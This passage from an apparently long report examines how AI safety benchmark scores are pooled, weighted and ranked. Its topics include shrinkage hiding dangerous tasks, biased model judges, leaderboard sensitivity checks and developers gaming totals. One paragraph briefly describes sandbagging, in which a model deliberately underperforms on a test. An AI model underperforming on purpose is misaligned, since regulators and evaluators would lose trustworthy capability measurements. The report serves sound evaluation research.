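| Using a micropipette | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
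| Virus production | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA quantification | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

After seeing these results, the researchers fitted a hierarchical model with effects for tasks and for each participant's skill. The estimated risk ratio for a new task of the same kind was 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that language models help. This summary is more useful than five inconclusive tests. It suggests a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with little or no benefit.

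Hong and colleagues' results are only weak evidence that pooling across tasks improves predictions. They used cross-validation, which measures how well a statistical model predicts results left out of the fit. The hierarchical version scored −309.0 and a version with independent tasks scored −310.8, where higher is better and each score had a standard error of about 16. Adding effects for individual participants improved the score by about 54 points, which suggests that modeling differences in skill between people mattered much more.

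The prediction for a new task also assumes that the five tasks are exchangeable, but some depended on others. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, and RNA quantification opened late in the trial. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate these effects from the language models' effect on individual tasks. They also caution against using their results to estimate the worst case for frontier models. An upper limit of 2.62 for a typical task in mid-2025 therefore doesn't limit the effect on the most dangerous task or the effect of the much stronger models of late 2026.

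### When shrinkage hides a dangerous task

Safety evaluators often look for exceptions, but partial pooling pulls exceptions towards the average. In the earlier example, the agent behaved unsafely in half its runs on one task, and the estimate was still 0.767. If that task involves access to a hospital's drug records, the agent's good behaviour in customer service shouldn't reassure anyone.

The estimate is this high because the evaluator has, in effect, assumed a population in which very dangerous tasks almost never occur. Under a beta distribution with parameters 18 and 2, only about one task in 26,000 has a true safe rate below 50%. The data don't clearly contradict this assumption. Such a population would produce five or fewer safe runs out of ten on about 1% of tasks, so an evaluator who tests 20 tasks has roughly a one in five chance of seeing at least one such result.

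We can reduce the problem by using a distribution with heavier tails, in which extreme tasks are less rare. For log-odds, statisticians often use Student's t distribution instead of the normal. In the beta example, we can assume that 95% of tasks come from the original population and that the other 5% are equally likely to have any safe rate.

| Result on the task | Original population | With 5% unusual tasks |
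|---|---|---|
| 10 safe runs of 10 | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| 5 safe runs of 10 | 0.767 | 0.666 |
| 50 safe runs of 100 | 0.567 | 0.504 |

The estimate for the perfect result stays the same, while the estimate for the bad result falls by ten points. With 100 runs, shrinkage almost disappears. But the 5% is also an assumption, and an evaluator with few tasks can't estimate it well.

Another option is to put the most serious tasks in a separate group with its own average, so that good results on ordinary tasks can't raise the estimates for the serious ones. The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing the results. Moving a task into its own group after it goes badly removes the protection against chance that shrinkage provides, and moving it back in with the ordinary tasks could hide a real danger.

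The evaluator can also report the whole posterior for the worst task instead of a single estimate. If the minimum standard were a safe rate of 75%, the task with five safe runs out of ten would pass on its estimate of 76.7%. But the posterior gives a 39% chance that the true rate is below the standard, and the version with unusual tasks gives 61%. Few people would approve an agent on that basis, so it would be sensible to run the task another 90 times. This takes more work, but the result depends much less on the choice of prior.

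Shrinkage can also favour unsafe models that have been tested less. A model that behaves safely half the time gets an estimated score of 0.767 after ten runs and 0.567 after 100, so the developer of an unsafe model would benefit from submitting fewer results. The organisers of a public leaderboard should therefore require the same number of runs for every model, or rank models by the lower end of the credible interval.

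### Related groups, few groups and bad measurements

Like meta-analysis, partial pooling requires exchangeability, which may not hold if some of the models come from the same developer. An evaluator can add a level for developers, so that a new model's estimate shrinks towards the average for its developer's models instead of the average for all models. Luettgau and colleagues suggest using one model's results to predict those of the next from the same developer. This could save a lot of testing when the models are similar. But if a change in training has made the new model less safe, its predecessor's good results will make it look safer than it is until there is enough new data.

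A model's score can also change when other models join the leaderboard, as it can with mean win rate. Suppose the population in the beta example is models on one task instead of tasks for one model. If several less safe models join and lower the population average from 0.9 to 0.8, and the prior still counts as 20 runs, the estimate for a model with ten safe runs out of ten falls from 0.933 to 0.867.

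With few groups, the prior on how much they differ has a large effect. In the first HiBayES demonstration, there were only two domains. The prior put a 95% probability on the standard deviation between domains being below about 0.2 log-odds, although coding and reasoning turned out to be about 1.8 log-odds apart. Thousands of answers kept the two estimates close to the raw scores anyway. With ten items per domain, the prior could have dominated. The weight on a domain's own result is roughly

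σ² / (σ² + v),

where v is the sampling variance of that result. For a domain with five correct answers out of ten, v is 0.4, so the weight is only about 2% if σ is 0.1, but 71% if σ is 1. An evaluator with only a few tasks should fit the hierarchical model with several reasonable priors and show how much the answer changes.

Some researchers prefer frequentist methods, which don't use priors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents software for small AI evaluations, takes this position but acknowledges that one of its recommendations is evidence in favour of Bayesian methods. It considers it a bigger problem that evaluators often report no uncertainty or run statistics directly on raw judge scores. Avoiding priors doesn't solve the problem of having few tasks.

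Fitting a hierarchical model doesn't make an incoherent estimand meaningful. If one test counts refusals as safe and another counts them as failures, the software will still estimate an α for each model, with an interval that describes uncertainty about an average that may not be useful to anyone. A large model-by-task variance can be a sign that something is wrong, but it doesn't show which test, if any, measures the right thing.

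A biased judge is even harder to detect. The AI Security Institute notes that some studies have found that language model judges give higher grades to longer responses and to models from their own family. It proposes Bayesian models that jointly estimate the judge's quality and the tested model's performance. An evaluator could add a term to the equation for each combination of judge and tested model, but with only one judge, the evaluator can't separate that term from α using the data. If a judge adds 0.5 to the log-odds of every response from one model, the results look exactly as they would if that model were safer. The evaluator therefore needs human labels for some of each model's responses.

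## Checking and reporting a combined score

To find out how much a combined score depends on the choice of tests, weights and judge, an evaluator can change them one at a time and recompute the ranking. Readers can do most of this too if the publisher provides each model's result on each test.

Some published totals don't match their parts, so recomputing them is a useful first step. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, includes HELM Safety results for eight models. It lists an average of 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the model's five scores (0.87, 0.93, 0.00, 0.94 and 0.75) average 0.70. The published figure matches the mean of the four nonzero scores, which leaves out the zero on the bias benchmark BBQ. Including the zero would move Gemini from a tie for fourth place to seventh.

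Gemini's zero on BBQ is probably a technical fault. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BBQ* explains that HELM runs this benchmark as forced multiple choice, and with three options per question, guessing would score about 0.33. Leaving the zero out may be right, but Gemini's average then covers four tests while the other models' averages cover five, and the table has no note about this.

### Five checks

| Check | What the evaluator does | Sign of a problem |
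|---|---|---|
| Drop each test | Recomputes the ranking without it | The leader changes, or the gaps between models nearly vanish |
| Vary the weights | Tries a range of weights chosen in advance | The leader changes within a range that reasonable people would accept |
| Change the judge | Regrades the saved responses with another judge or new instructions | One model's score moves much more than the others' |
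| Add and remove models | Recomputes the ranking for a different group | Two models swap places although their own results are the same |
| Count the changes | Records each model's place in every recomputation | A model's place varies widely |

*Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reproduces HELM Safety results from October 2025 for six models. Their average scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.98, but without HarmBench they would have ranged only from 0.95 to 0.98. HarmBench had a fifth of the weight but produced most of the differences, because nearly every model did well on the other four tests. As a result, the overall ranking was close to the ranking on HarmBench alone.

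### The checks on a real leaderboard

*DeepSight* has a more varied table, which covers 14 models from 2024 and 2025 on nine tests of severe risks such as manipulation, deception and deliberate underperformance. Each entry is a safety rate, and a model's overall score is the plain mean of its nine rates. The paper treats three of the tests (MASK, DeceptionBench and BeHonest) as measures of honesty, so we can recompute the ranking with those three merged into one. The table below gives the top nine models by plain mean, with their rank among all 14 in brackets.

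| Model | Plain mean | Worst score | Honesty tests merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | **74.9 (1)** | 1.1 (tied 13) | 74.4 (2) |
| GPT-4o | 73.6 (2) | **33.3 (1)** | **76.6 (1)** |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.1 (3) | 23.3 (8) | 73.3 (6) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.3 (4) | 31.1 (4) | 74.3 (3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.9 (5) | 4.4 (tied 10) | 70.0 (9) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.2 (6) | 32.2 (tied 2) | 72.8 (7) |
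| Mistral Small 24B | 69.5 (7) | 32.2 (tied 2) | 73.5 (5) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.2 (8) | 27.8 (7) | 73.8 (4) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.4 (9) | 2.2 (12) | 69.1 (10) |

Kimi falls from first place to a tie for last under the worst-score rule. All 14 models have their lowest score on the manipulation test, so the rule ranks them on only that one of the nine tests. That would make sense only if a point on the manipulation test meant the same as a point on the others, but the manipulation test may just be harder.

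Merging the honesty tests puts GPT-4o first and moves Claude Sonnet 4.5 from fifth to ninth. The case for merging is weaker than it was for the near copies in the invented table. Although all three tests cover honesty, their results correlate with one another at only 0.19 to 0.45 across the 14 models. These correlations don't make merging necessary, but an evaluator who thinks honesty deserves one seventh of the weight should still merge the tests.

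Removing one test at a time changes the leader in three of nine cases. GPT-4o takes first place when the removed test is MASK, DeceptionBench or WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge. Without WMDP, Kimi falls to fourth. The same three models fill the top three places in six of the nine cases, so the top group is more stable than the order within it.

The weights matter about as much. Raising the manipulation test's weight from 11.1% to 14.5% and reducing the others equally is enough to tie GPT-4o with Kimi. If each weight varies independently between 0.5 and 1.5 times its equal share, GPT-4o beats Kimi in just under a quarter of cases.

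Rescoring with a different judge requires the saved responses, but the table shows how large a judging error would matter. Kimi leads GPT-4o by a total of 11.5 points across the nine tests, so a judge that overrated Kimi by 12 points on one test could account for the whole lead. An error of this size is plausible on any test that uses a model as judge, because rewording the judge's instructions in Zhang's experiment moved one model's harmful rate by 20 points and another's by 2.

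Adding or removing a model can reorder the others when scores depend on which models are in the group, which can't happen with a plain mean. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) rescales each of four measures so that the safest of its twelve models gets 100 and the least safe gets 0, then takes the geometric mean of the four. A model with a zero on any measure therefore gets a total of zero, as Qwen2.5-0.5B does. The paper offers this score only as a description and points out that two of the measures correlate at 0.996, so the score counts attack success twice.

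If we rescale DeepSight's nine tests in the same way and average them, GPT-4o leads with 71.7, followed by Kimi with 71.2 and GPT-5.2 with 69.6. Without DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o stays first with 72.3, but GPT-5.2 moves up to second with 68.6 and Kimi falls to third with 66.0. DeepSeek-R1 had by far the lowest score on one test, so including it pushed the other models' rescaled scores on that test close together.

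Chance could also explain Kimi's 1.3-point lead over GPT-4o in the original ranking. DeepSight's scores are all multiples of 1/32 on one test and 1/90 on the manipulation test, so these tests probably have 32 and 90 items. If so, sampling error on these two tests alone gives the lead a standard error of about 0.9 points. The table has no error ranges. A fair summary would be that Kimi and GPT-4o are close, with opposite strengths, and that their order depends on how much manipulation matters.

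### Few items and a model as judge

Small tests like these need different statistical methods from large benchmarks. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* used simulations to find which methods work with 15 to 100 items. The paper's free software package, evalstats, uses the results to pick a method automatically.

The paper warns against bootstrap intervals because they were too narrow in almost all its simulations. If a model passes all 30 items on a test, every resample also contains only passes, so the bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which the paper recommends for a single pass rate, runs from 89% to 100%. To compare models, evalstats gives an interval for each difference and sorts the models into rank bands, which are groups of models that the data can't separate.

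When a model grades the answers, evaluators often check that it agrees with people on a sample, then analyse its scores as if people had given them. In the simulations, this could produce false differences between equally good systems. For ratings from 1 to 5, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect, and fell to its normal level only above 0.99. This is probably because large random errors hide a judge's small bias towards one system, while smaller errors let the same bias show up as a statistically significant difference. For yes/no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk but didn't remove it.

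The paper's solution is prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to correct the judge's results. In its simplest form,

corrected rate = judge's rate on all responses + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled ones.

Suppose a judge counts 92% of a model's 1,000 responses as safe. On 100 responses picked at random, people count 88 as safe and the judge counts 93. The judge's rate is 5 points too high on this sample, so the corrected rate is 92 − 5, or 87%. Unlike the correction based on the judge's error rates, this doesn't involve dividing by a small number. The full method also gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

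Labels and judge scores together are worth about

1 / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

times as many labels alone, where n is the number of labelled responses, N is the total and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. With 100 labels, 1,000 responses and a ρ² of 0.4, the evaluator gets the precision of about 156 labels. The paper considers a judge worth using at about this level and too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2.

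Evalstats doesn't report statistics when there are fewer than 15 items or, if it is correcting a judge's scores, fewer than 15 human labels. The correction also needs at least 50 judged items. The method requires the human-labeled responses to be a random sample, so labeling only the ones that look suspicious will bias the correction. Even with a random sample, the intervals apply to one test at a time and don't cover uncertainty about which tests to include or how to weight them.

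### What to publish

The publisher should first state the estimand, the quantity the combined score is meant to estimate, because without one the score may have no clear meaning. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* presents a Risk Index that averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. One test measures overconfidence on exam questions, and another measures how useful a model is for answering risky virology questions. Claude Opus 4.5 had the safest score, 33.6, but that score isn't the frequency of any one kind of event.

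The full table of models and tests should come next, including any missing or failed results, so that readers can repeat the checks. The report should also give a reason for each weight, even if all the weights are equal. When grading companies, the Future of Life Institute instead lets each expert reviewer decide how much each indicator counts within a subject area. This uses their expertise, but readers can't recompute a grade or test how it depends on the weights unless the reviewers record their weights.

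This example of a complete entry uses the invented models. The estimand is the share of acceptable behaviour on the service described earlier, where only 1% of interactions are harmful requests. Each test again has 200 items.

| Model | Estimated share (95% interval) | Lowest and highest test score | Harmful requests helped | Harmless requests refused | Agent runs with misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
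| C | 95.2 (92.6 to 97.9) | 78 and 99 | 21% | 5% | 1% |
| B | 85.7 (81.3 to 90.2) | 85 and 92 | 11% | 15% | 8% |
| A | 63.4 (57.3 to 69.4) | 60 and 98 | 3% | 40% | 10% |

C is clearly first on this estimand, and given the intervals, chance is unlikely to explain its lead. But the same row shows that C helps with about a fifth of harmful requests, which barely affects the total because such requests are rare. The lowest and highest scores give a rough idea of the spread between tasks. With more tests, the publisher could add a prediction interval, but four are too few for a useful one.

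It's better to publish only the separate scores if the checks show that which model ranks first depends on a disputed weight, or if nobody can name a decision that the combined score would inform. A combined score may be useful if the ranking is stable, as long as the separate scores appear beside it and not in an appendix.

### What a total can do for different users

The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) presents one set of daily model scores as useful to buyers, builders and regulators. These groups make different decisions, so a combined score that helps one may be useless to another.

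A buyer can use a total to make a shortlist if its weights resemble how the buyer will use the model. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a procurement case that compared Borealis, a family of models, with Gemma on four packs of Norwegian test scenarios. The total shows which family is ahead on average, and the results for each pack show which risks account for the difference. The total can also show when a larger model isn't worth paying for. The 27-billion-parameter Borealis model scored 43.7 and the 12-billion-parameter one scored 42.3. Over ten runs each, the standard deviations were about 5 and 4 points, so run-to-run variation could easily explain the gap. A buyer might choose the smaller model if the scores for each pack are also similar.

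Many of the problems in this report are easier to avoid when a developer compares versions of one model, because the developer can keep the items, judge and number of attempts the same and has every response. The total can then serve as an alarm, because a sudden fall means that something has gone wrong. But the total can also stay the same when some scores get worse. Suppose an update to model B lowers its scores on harmful requests from 90 and 88 to 84 and 82, and raises its score on harmless requests from 85 to 97. Its plain average is still 88.75, although it now helps with about 50% more harmful requests. The developer should therefore set an alarm for each test as well as for the total.

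A combined score is least useful to a regulator who has to apply a threshold. If the threshold were a plain average of 85, all three invented models would pass, including A, which refuses 40% of harmless requests, and C, which helps with a fifth of harmful ones. Setting a separate minimum standard for each measure prevents this. FAR.AI has published one for safeguards against misuse. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes it as a set of attacks that every leading model should withstand, using defences that other developers already have in place. A model that falls short is weaker than it needs to be, but FAR.AI stresses that meeting the standard doesn't certify a model as secure. FAR.AI also argues that attackers will look for the weakest model they can reach. A good average across companies therefore gives a regulator little reassurance if one widely available model is easy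 to break.

A researcher who wants to estimate expected harm needs the failure rate on each test, which an average hides, and can use a combined score at most as a label for the finished estimate. The researcher may also need to know what the model is capable of. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-5 outperforms GPT-2 at most tasks but may be less safe because of what its abilities make possible. Two models with the same failure rate can pose very different risks if only one can give an attacker working instructions.

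### How a published total changes behaviour

Once customers or regulators look at a total score, developers have a reason to raise it as cheaply as possible. If a test has weight w, and improving its score by one point costs c dollars, each dollar spent on it raises the total by w/c. A developer who cares only about the total will therefore work on the test with the highest w/c, whether or not it covers the most serious harm.

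In the invented table, training that raises the score on one test of harmful requests by four points will probably raise the score on its near copy as well, which adds two points to the plain average. A four-point gain in agent behaviour adds only one point and may cost more, because agent runs are expensive. The cheaper gains can also make a model worse in other ways. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites research in which gains in safety reduced accuracy and gains in privacy reduced fairness, and it finds no framework for handling such trade-offs.

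Repeated attempts at a test can raise a score without improving the model. Suppose a developer has ten versions of model B that are equally safe but fail on different items by chance. With 200 items per test, the best of the ten will score about 1.7 points above their true average, which is more than twice B's lead over C in the plain average.

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticise benchmarks. They sorted the criticisms into nine overlapping groups. Gaming and misaligned incentives were among the recurring problems. They found that commercial competition often rewards record scores at the expense of broader social concerns. To show what companies will spend, they cite an estimate that OpenAI used hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning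 benchmark.

Gaming can also mean scoring too low. Eriksson and colleagues cover research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. They also note that benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act. A developer whose model is close to the threshold for systemic risk could benefit from a lower capability score, just as it benefits from a higher safety score.

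The review by Eriksson and colleagues is good evidence of what can go wrong with benchmarks. It can't be used to estimate what share of benchmarks have these faults, because the reviewers started from one critical paper, followed its citations, and kept only publications whose main subject was problems with benchmarks.

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, scored individual benchmarks instead. They reviewed the documentation of 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead a decision-maker, along with 196 precautions. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, multiplies the severity of each failure by its likelihood, which starts at 1. A benchmark earns points for precautions that reduce either. For example, unlimited test runs by developers have a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls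 from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

BenchRisk adds up these points separately for five dimensions and converts each total to a scale from 0 to 100. Most benchmarks scored lowest on longevity, which measures protection against becoming unreliable over time, for instance because developers train on the test items. On this dimension, 24 of the 26 benchmarks scored below 30.

| Benchmark | Longevity | Mean of five dimensions | Lowest dimension |
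|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 74 | 51 |
| BBQ | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | 38 | 0 |
| AIR-Bench | 4 | 34 | 4 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 5 | 30 | 5 |

BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam are two of the five tests in HELM Safety, so the combined score relies partly on tests with little protection against training on their items. AILuminate is better protected, largely because it keeps its official prompts and judge private. If developers had the judge, they could run it on every response and block whatever it flagged. The model would then get a perfect score even if the judge missed many harmful responses.

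The exact BenchRisk scores deserve some caution. They measure documented precautions, not how often a benchmark has misled anyone, and the severity ratings come from expert judgement. Five people who scored BBQ separately agreed only moderately, at 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the people behind BenchRisk also worked on AILuminate, which scored highest, although some worked on BBQ too. McGregor and colleagues found some sign that models take longer to master benchmarks with high longevity scores, but they compared only seven benchmarks and say that is far too few to draw a conclusion.

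McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that keeping items private also makes a benchmark less useful for research, because outsiders can't reproduce the results or study individual failures. A publisher can reduce this problem by releasing a separate practice set, as MLCommons does for AILuminate, and by giving independent auditors access to the private items. Limiting how often developers can submit a model, and counting every submission instead of only the best, would reduce the benefit of a lucky score. None of these measures corrects bad weights, so if the total still gives the most credit for the easiest improvement, an honest developer has the same incentive to work on that first.
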